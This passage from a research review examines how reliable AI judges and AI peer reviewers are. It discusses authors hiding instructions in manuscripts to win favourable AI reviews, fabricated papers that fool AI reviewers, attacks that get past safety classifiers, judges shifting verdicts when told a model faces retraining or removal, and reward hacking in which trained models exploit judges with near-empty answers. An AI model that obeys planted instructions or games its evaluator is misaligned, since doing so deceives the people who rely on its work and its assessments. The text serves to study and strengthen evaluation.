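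These results do not show that detailed criteria are unnecessary. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so the evidence that an official answer can replace criteria comes from the other nine. On the essays, the judges gave all six writers almost the same mark, whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

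Lin had no human marks, which could have settled this. The judges gave an empty answer sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average. These basic checks would expose a judge that rewards everything, but they barely test how well the judges mark half-right answers, which are the hardest to mark.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. If BenGER had used only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B to judge models' solutions, it would have found almost no difference in their strictness and missed that both were far too lenient. Lin's judges may be more accurate, since they are newer models and most of the questions have clearer answers than a legal case, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

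### Empty and persuasive answers

An official answer can also help a bad submission. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, on short answers to school science questions. The model received the question, a reference answer and a list of permitted verdicts. In the adversarial tests, the team replaced students' answers with text that contained no science: empty phrases, praise for the answer, requests for a high mark, and imitations of instructions or of the format of a grade.

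The judge rejected more than 90% of the replacements of every kind. A single generic word, one of the least sophisticated replacements, received credit more often than a passage of self-praise. The judge marked the word as correct in 4.6% of cases and partially correct in another 5%. In these cases, it took an explanation from the reference answer and credited the student with writing it. It rejected the self-praise 95.2% of the time. Most of the rest received partial credit, because the judge treated the praise as a student's comment on the work and not as an attempt to influence the mark.

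A student would gain little from either method. If partial credit were worth half a mark, someone who gave the one-word answer to every question would score about 7%. The judge's errors on honest answers were a bigger problem. It agreed with the human label on 76% of answers (kappa 0.51) when choosing between "correct" and "incorrect", but on only 57% (kappa 0.34) when choosing among five labels. Repeating the grading did not solve this. Even when all ten runs chose the same one of the five labels, that label was wrong 36% of the time.

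Deng and colleagues attribute the high rejection rate to the marking instructions in the prompt, but did not run the attacks without them, so the cause is uncertain. The replacement texts were also worthless as answers, which made them easy to reject. A student seeking extra marks would more likely add persuasive text to a partially correct answer. Persuasion might have more effect on such answers, because the judge's most common error on honest work was confusing partially correct answers with correct ones.

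## AI reviewers of scientific papers: expert comparison, hidden instructions and fabricated results

A scientific paper is supposed to report something new, so its reviewers, unlike examiners who set the question, have no official answer to compare it with. Journals give them only broad headings such as soundness and significance, so they have to decide for themselves which faults matter, and two competent reviews of the same paper may have little in common. Reviewers also usually see only the manuscript, whereas PaperBench's judge could read the code and the log of a fresh run.

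A model can review papers to give authors feedback on what to fix or to help a conference decide what to accept, but doing one well is weak evidence that it can do the other well.

### Rating reviews one criticism at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared individual criticisms from human and AI reviewers instead of overall scores. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose human reviews and originally submitted manuscripts were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as agents that could open supplementary files and code and search the web, except the publisher's site. The team split each human review into single criticisms, following the reviewer's bullet points, numbering and paragraphs. The models listed their criticisms separately, up to five per paper.

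Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating the 2,960 criticisms. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2 and, for those rated above 0, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism with the top rating on all three counted as "fully positive". Each scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewers of the paper.

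| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more significant. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant.

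The limit of five criticisms probably raised the models' averages by favouring reviews that left out minor points, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. The best human reviewers wrote much more, and the scientists gave these reviewers' criticisms 544 fully positive ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have received about twice as many good criticisms from the best human, along with more minor ones. That may be why the scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review to be at least as good as the best human's in only 48.6% of cases.

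On 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms. They agreed about significance 59.9% of the time and about correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa for correctness was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of incorrect criticisms, which is a fair explanation. The figures also imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed in little more than a third of cases. A single rating is therefore not reliable, though the averages can still show differences between reviewers.

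This also complicates the team's plan to have models do the rating. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But a judge that called every criticism correct would agree with them about 89% of the time, so this figure does not show that Opus can recognise an incorrect one.

### What the models missed and what they noticed

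In their written comments, the scientists most often complained that a model lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Models also overlooked parts of the papers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript devoted an equation and several lines to that correction.

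The scientists most often praised the models' checks of statistics and methods, then their reading of code. When reviewing one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the source code and found that readers could not tell which version the authors had run. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long.

A single model covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human did (26%). About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct, so one AI reviewer can add correct criticisms that a human panel missed. A second AI reviewer adds less, because models often make the same criticisms as one another. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of pairs from two models made the same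 point, compared with 3% from two humans. The models' figure is higher partly because they wrote fewer criticisms. Two reviewers who share one criticism match on 1 pair in 25 if each wrote five, but on 1 in 100 if each wrote ten. If human reviewers had written lists as short as the models' and shared criticisms at their usual rate, only about 6% of their pairs would have matched.

### What authors and reviewers found useful

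The largest trial of AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, using a Python interpreter and web search in some stages, then criticised and revised its draft review. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers and gave no scores or recommendations.

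In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria, most clearly for finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated, so attitudes to AI may have influenced the ratings in either direction.

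Biswas and colleagues also had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, while a single prompt found 42.9%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (44.8%). The stage that looked specifically for significance errors had found 53.2% of them, so the system found some errors but left them out of the final review. The test did not measure how many false objections the system raised.

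False objections do less harm when only the author sees them, because an author can easily discard a wrong objection, while a program committee that relied on it might reject a sound paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback before they submit, and ICML offered it for about 4,500 papers in January 2026. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that only 64.8% of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Even so, more than a third said it had found a significant error in their theoretical results that took over an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. Authors who found the tool helpful may have been more likely to answer the survey.

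### Predicting acceptance

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it, includes an Automated Reviewer. It writes five reviews of a paper, and the model then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and accepts or rejects the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy was 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 0.66 on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training.

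Human committees also disagree a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recount that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. A committee that accepted a quarter of papers at random would have rejected three quarters of the papers the other had accepted, so the decisions were not arbitrary, but no reviewer could predict them very accurately. Yamada and colleagues calculate that one human committee's decisions match the other's with a balanced accuracy of 0.66, and conclude that their AI reviewer performs on par with humans.

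However, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee make very different errors. The Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of the rejected papers from 2025 and wrongly rejected 17% of the accepted ones. The human committee's rates were 17% and 52%, respectively. The table applies these rates to 1,000 submissions of which a conference accepted 320 (32%, close to ICLR's acceptance rate in 2025).

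| | Accepted from the 320 | Accepted from the 680 | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 154 | 116 | 270 |
| Automated Reviewer | 266 | 354 | 620 |

A conference with room for 320 papers could not use the second set of decisions. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of acceptances but would also reject more of the papers that the conference accepted. Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 for their reviewer than for humans (0.67 against 0.49), but F1 rises with the share of papers that deserve acceptance, and that share was larger in their 2025 sample. At that share, the human error rates would give an F1 of about 0.57.

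Leniency is a particular problem when an AI reviewer assesses papers by AI systems, as the Automated Reviewer does for the AI Scientist. In *MLReplicate* (2026), experts reviewed ten AI-written papers that an automated reviewer had accepted, and were markedly more critical than it was. Some of that gap is expected, because the papers a noisy reviewer accepts tend to be ones it overrated.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews. A detection program had classed 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, but a higher average AI score only 71% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the human scores because there were nearly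 four times as many human reviews, so a paper's human average usually combined more scores and was less noisy. Area chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked machine-written.

### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

In July 2025, reporters from Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI tools to review the paper favourably. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science (Crouse, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 such papers and argues that the true number is probably higher, because authors could add the instructions for peer review and remove them before publication.

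Heise online's *Give only positive reviews* reports that some of those who hid instructions in papers defended them as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers. The defence is weak, because a trap for reviewers who use AI would need to leave a recognisable trace in the review, and a request for praise mainly benefits the author. *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reported plans to withdraw some of the papers. ICML's organisers called the practice scientific misconduct (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added that a ban on AI reviewing did not excuse it, just as an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is at fault even if reviewers are forbidden to take bribes.

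ICML's 2026 rules forbid authors to include such hidden instructions, and the penalty is rejection without review. The rules for reviewers vary more. ICLR 2026 let reviewers use language models to write reviews. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer one of two policies: one banned language models entirely, and the other allowed their use for understanding papers and polishing text. NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading submissions to chatbots, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

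To enforce these bans, organisers have hidden their own instructions in submissions. These instructions leave a trace in any review that a model writes from the file. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML caught 506 reviewers using models after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them. The hidden text also misled one NeurIPS reviewer, who told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instructions.

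In the ICML trial's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. Those instructions affected only the wording of the review, and models may follow a demand for a high score less often. None of the reports on the 2025 preprints shows that the hidden text made a review more favorable.

Authors can also raise scores without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding experiments, for about $0.25 each. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a 1-to-10 scale.

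### Fabricated experiments

A conference can search a file for hidden text and delete it. An invented table of results is harder to deal with, because the manuscript may contain no sign that the experiment never ran. A reviewer can check whether the numbers are plausible and consistent, but a careful fabricator will choose numbers that pass those checks.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers around invented data, using several methods to make them persuasive. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. To set an acceptance threshold, the team first had the same models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions, then chose the score that came closest to reproducing the conference's 31.7% acceptance rate. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the method, so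 the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions. At a slightly lower threshold, the reviewers accepted 82% of the papers written with the most successful method.

At least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the method. But o3 still gave 26% to 52% of the papers it questioned a score high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with such a concern not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the concern.

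That rule would help only if the concerns distinguished fabricated papers from real ones. The team tested this on 50 fabricated and 50 real papers. When the models had to look for fabrication as part of their review, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, and the other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers. When looking for fabrication was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones.

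All three reviewer models date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. The study also didn't test human reviewers, who might be fooled just as often if they saw only the manuscript. But the generator had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them, so a determined author could probably fool them more often.

Reviewers with access to code and logs can check a paper's numbers against them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Into the Unknown* that an automated judge with access to both failed 114 of 135 agent-written papers on integrity, most often because the papers claimed work that the agent had not done or contradicted the agent's own records. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that matches each claim in a paper to the code or data that could confirm or refute it, and also reruns selected experiments. Reruns are useful because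 logs can be fabricated along with the results.

Neither BadScientist nor *Into the Unknown* had the same reviewer assess the same papers with and without these files, so it is still unknown how much the files improve detection. They are also not always available. Kim and colleagues studied 82 papers from journals with unusually open reviewing, and about a quarter had no code for a reviewer to read.

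## Stress tests that alter the submission, the rubric or the context

Researchers often test AI judges by changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and comparing the verdicts. For example, a researcher could have an AI reviewer assess the same paper with and without code and logs to find out whether they help. The researcher does not need to know the correct score, only how the score should respond to the change.

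Some changes, such as extra blank lines or a paraphrase, should not affect the verdict. If they do, the judge is reacting to something irrelevant. Other changes should reverse the verdict, such as removing a result that a criterion requires or inverting the criterion itself. If the verdict stays the same, the judge has missed something that matters. Harmless changes alone are a poor test because a judge that passes every submission without reading it would never react to them.

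The researcher also has to regrade exact copies to allow for run-to-run variation. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) measured all of this for three judges that scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote most of the changes.

| Judge | Accuracy | Score changed on exact copies | Score changed after harmless changes | Score fell after damaging changes |
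|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |

Gemma, a small older model, gave the steadiest judgments but missed nearly half of the damage. DeepSeek detected the most damage, but its judgments also shifted most often after harmless changes. About a third of those shifts would probably have occurred without any change. A model that is steady on exact copies may still be unsteady under harmless changes. When Gemma compared pairs of answers based on web searches, it changed 0.4% of its verdicts on exact copies and 13.8% after harmless changes.

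### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND, a US research organisation, that automates such tests. One language model alters each item, another checks that the altered version deserves the intended verdict, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. Harmless changes adjust the spacing in one of three ways, or paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the answer. A damaging change rewrites the answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric. For work marked on a scale, the software also generates new items to match each possible mark.

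The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. In HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judge decides whether an AI system's answer is harmful. PERSUADE contains school students' essays, marked from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains records of AI agents responding to harmful requests.

For the essays, the table gives the average error and the share of marks that exactly matched the expected mark, both averaged over the four judges.

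| Change to the essay | Exact matches | Average error (marks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Layout, three versions | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% | 1.30, 0.50, 0.68 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| Longer | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Shorter | 47.5% | 0.83 |
| New essay written for a given mark | 68.0% | 0.34 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrasing does. The essay results are weak evidence for this, because the judges did about as badly on exact copies as on essays with a new layout. Most of the misses probably reflect ordinary disagreement about the right mark. Paraphrasing also produced a larger average error than two of the three layout changes, and each test used only ten essays.

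The judges showed a different weakness on the two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench. On FORTRESS, they gave the expected verdict on 83% of exact copies but on only 50% of answers rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict. Among changes that should not affect the verdict, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than layout changes did on FORTRESS, but less on HarmBench.

Each of the four judges gave the expected verdict no more than 40% of the time on at least one essay test and at least one HarmBench test. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, had the highest average on both safety benchmarks.

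Agent transcripts are closer to complex technical work, because the evidence is spread over many steps. In the harness, one model plans edits to particular messages and another makes them in order, using a running summary to keep later messages consistent. The judges graded 16 transcripts edited to break the rubric and 16 edited to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet for this test because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its reasoning. GPT-4o and Llama each graded 29 of the 32 transcripts correctly, while Opus and Gemini each graded 26 correctly. Opus missed five of the 16 violations, whereas Gemini mainly erred by reporting violations where there were none, in four of the 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric. A difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the judges, though missed violations and false reports would matter differently to an evaluator.

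Reviewers accepted the automatically altered essays and safety answers unchanged, but had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations. Dev and colleagues blame this mainly on the safety training of the model that wrote the edits.

Passing such tests does not establish that a judge is accurate. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) ran RAND's harness without human review on 11 judges that check whether a summary is faithful to its source. Pass rates had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark. Their own system, which works out which changes matter for each criterion before generating any, reached 0.85. With so few judges, the true correlation for RAND's harness could be considerably higher than 0.10, but they argue convincingly that whether a change is harmless depends on the criterion. A layout change is harmless for a faithfulness criterion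 but not for one about professional appearance. Added detail should lower a score for brevity and may raise one for coverage. MBABench-2.0 has 36 formatting criteria, so an evaluator would have to decide separately for each criterion which changes are harmless.

### Inverting the criterion or the answer

A judge might also give a verdict without properly considering what the criterion requires. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) suspected this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* after training a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of health criteria alone, without the answers. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. This could simply mean that some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the team also inverted criteria from HealthBench and had the judge grade the same answers again.

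The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024. It reversed its verdict between the two versions of the criterion on only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those written by Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the other answers failed under both versions (82.4% of all Gemma answers and 64.7% of all Llama answers).

A judge can be right to fail an answer on both the original criterion and its inverted version. For example, if the original requires the answer to recommend a drug and the inverted version requires it to advise against that drug, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the inverted criteria reversed the meaning, but this would not necessarily exclude such cases. The low reversal rates may therefore make the judge look worse than it was.

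A companion test, which gives clearer evidence, used 493 criteria. For each one, another model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of the pairs. Overall, it passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. Random verdicts would give equal pass rates, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance.

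These figures should not be applied to frontier judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, the MBABench-2.0 judge, missed only 3.4% of the violations planted in spreadsheets. Cheaper current models are less dependable. When Hassell and colleagues damaged correct solutions to school mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict in 41% or 55% of cases, depending on which model had written the changes. Gemma 3 4B did so in about 10%. Some of the damage, such as a broken format, may have left the mathematics correct, so the ideal rate could be below 100%. No one seems to have published a test of a frontier judge with inverted criteria.

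Reordering a rubric's criteria can change a judge's scores. When Hassell and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9% of its MT-Bench scores, compared with 4.0% on exact copies. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

### Changing how the judge must answer

A judge may also contradict itself when only the required answer format changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to judge short texts, once with a rating from 1 to 5 and once with a label such as yes or no. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Both answers understate the similarity, though they do not flatly contradict each other because 3 is the middle of the scale.

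The team then traced which internal connections influenced each verdict. Ratings and labels relied on many of the same components in the middle and later layers. Separate components then turned the judgement into a number or a word, and Feldhus and colleagues locate the inconsistency in this last stage. A judge may therefore assess a text correctly but report the result inaccurately. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters and the texts were short, so the explanation may not hold for a frontier model grading a repository.

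The rating scale also affects scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. They found that 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale. Rounding alone cannot explain this, because whole marks on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a score by at most 10. Some of the scales were unusual, such as one from 0.74 to 1.48, which moved 24.0% of scores this far. An ordinary 0–100 scale still moved 10.7%, although part of that is probably run-to-run variation. Scores were less stable when the judge had to assess quality than when it could check an answer, and the stronger of the 17 judges in the study generally gave more stable scores.

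*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that about one text in five moves to a different category when the design of the scale changes. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found that a 0–100 scale gave only as much detail as 7 to 12 equally used levels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. A judge's accuracy measured on one scale may therefore not hold on another.

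### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

Information about the consequences of a grade should not affect the grade. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three open-weight judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. The judges saw each answer four times, once with neutral instructions and once with each of three added statements: that low scores would cause the model to be retrained, that low scores would cause it to be permanently removed, and that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users.

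The largest effect in the main results was on subtly harmful answers. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that statement to make judges stricter.

The study reports an average shift of about 3 percentage points towards leniency on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Its detailed results imply a smaller shift of 1.6 points when averaged over all judges, statements and types of answer, with 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. On MT-Bench, the judges became stricter towards answers that refused the request. Stated consequences can evidently change verdicts, but not always in the same direction. The study included no proprietary frontier model.

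Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 verdicts. The search terms included "consequence" and "production", which are common words in discussions of dangerous chemicals, so a count of zero is surprising and may mean the search did not work. In any case, an evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving the consequences out of the judge's instructions.

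### When someone has optimised the submission

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines whether modern safety judges do worse on text produced to get past them, as the early essay-scoring program e-rater did. The researchers used several attack methods to try to make four open-weight models give harmful answers. A first judge screened the answers, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. By the published counts, only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful, though the paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake.

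Four other judges, all specialised safety classifiers, then graded a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, although earlier tests had found that such judges agreed closely with people.

Optimisation explains only part of the fall in accuracy. People labelled only answers that had already fooled one judge or been flagged by it, which left out most of the easy cases. Answers to plain requests, without any special attack, were also hard to judge. One classifier correctly judged 45% of these answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The results are still a good reason not to apply an accuracy figure for one kind of submission to another, but they do not give an error rate for frontier judges or for technical work.

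The clearest effect of optimisation came from making many attempts. If a judge makes a favourable mistake on a share $f$ of attempts, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

A judge with an error rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 independent attempts. One attack method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it appeared the most successful, but it came last once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. An agent that writes many versions of a submission and hands in the one a judge scores highest would benefit from rare errors in the same way.

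### A three-version test for a complex submission

Controlled changes can also test a judge on long technical work. Take a replication of a machine-learning paper whose main finding is that a new method beats a baseline. The evaluator prepares three versions:

- Version A is sound.
- Version B has one decisive fault. It tests the new method on data that the method saw in training, so the method's lead over the baseline means nothing. The evaluator reruns the code so that the logs and results match the fault.
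- Version C has the same fault and results as B, but a clearer README, tidier tables and more confident wording. It adds no false claims, because these would be a separate test.

Experts who do not know which version is which confirm that version A meets the criterion about the main finding and that versions B and C do not. The judge then grades every version several times, each time in a new conversation.

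| Comparison | What it estimates | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradings of the same version | Run-to-run variation | No differences |
| A with the experts' verdict | False fails on sound work | A always passes |
| B with the experts' verdict | False passes on plainly presented faults | B always fails |
| Pass rate of A minus that of B | Ability to detect the fault | 100 points |
| Pass rate of C minus that of B | Effect of presentation on faulty work | 0 points |
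| Pass rate of A minus that of C | Ability to detect the fault behind better presentation | 100 points |

Suppose the judge passes A in 94% of gradings, B in 20% and C in 35%. It detects the fault fairly well, but better presentation raises the false-pass rate by 15 points. The difference between A and B, 74 points, is Youden's $J$ for plainly presented work. $J$ falls to 59 points for polished work, so an evaluator should not use error rates from A and B to correct the scores of polished submissions.

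Presentation probably influences current judges. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident style and a more cautious one without changing their scientific content. AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured the confident versions. But the cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The reviewers may have been penalising unusually heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence.

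The difference between B and C could mean either that polish hides the fault or that it raises every score. A fourth version, sound and polished, would help to separate these effects. If polish raises the pass rate as much for sound work as for faulty work, the judge probably just scores polished work more generously. This comparison only works if A's pass rate has room to rise, so the evaluator should also look at criteria that the fault does not affect. If B scores lower than A on those too, the fault is influencing unrelated verdicts.

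One replication with one fault is not enough to estimate a general error rate. The evaluator needs many replications and several kinds of fault, including some copied from real failures, since planted errors can be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. For $m$ replications and $r$ gradings of each version, the variance of the average difference between B and C is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_C^2}{r}\right),$$

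where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between replications, and $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ are the average variances of a single verdict on each version. Regrading reduces only the second term. With $\tau = 0.3$ and single-verdict variances of 0.1, 30 replications with five gradings per version would give a 95% margin of about 13 points. Grading each version 20 times would reduce the margin to 11 points, while using 60 replications with five gradings each would reduce it to 9.

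## Training a model against a judge as a stress test

Training a model on a judge's verdicts tests the judge on whatever the model produces, whereas controlled alterations test it only on faults that someone thought to insert. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. False passes that are rare on ordinary work can therefore become common. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task.

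### How a rare false pass spreads

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a set of hard problems succeed 20% of the time. In 1% of its answers, the model uses an empty trick instead, which the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time. The judge makes no other errors. After each round, the developer keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to use the trick as often as it occurs among them. If honest attempts get no better, each round multiplies the odds of the trick by

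$$\frac{\text{acceptance rate of the trick}}{\text{acceptance rate of honest attempts}} = \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.5.$$

| Round | Answers that use the trick | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 4% | 96% |
| 2 | 17% | 85% |
| 3 | 48% | 57% |
| 4 | 81% | 28% |

The judge does not change during training, but its accuracy falls sharply because the model increasingly produces the one kind of answer the judge gets wrong.

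The trick spreads more slowly on easier problems. If honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time, the trick would need 40 rounds instead of four to appear in more than half of the answers. A trick that the judge accepts less often than honest attempts would disappear. Real models usually also get better at the task during training, which reduces the trick's advantage.

### Near-empty answers that judges accepted

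*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, a failed training run in which the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only a phrase announcing a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding these answers even though it was given the correct one for comparison.

The team then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks, to questions from five datasets in mathematics and general reasoning. They also measured some of these judges' agreement with human labels on 500 ordinary answers.

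| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Highest false-pass rate | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 more near-empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

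OpenAI's o1 averaged 6.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, so its kappa did not reflect that it accepted two thirds of the near-empty ones.

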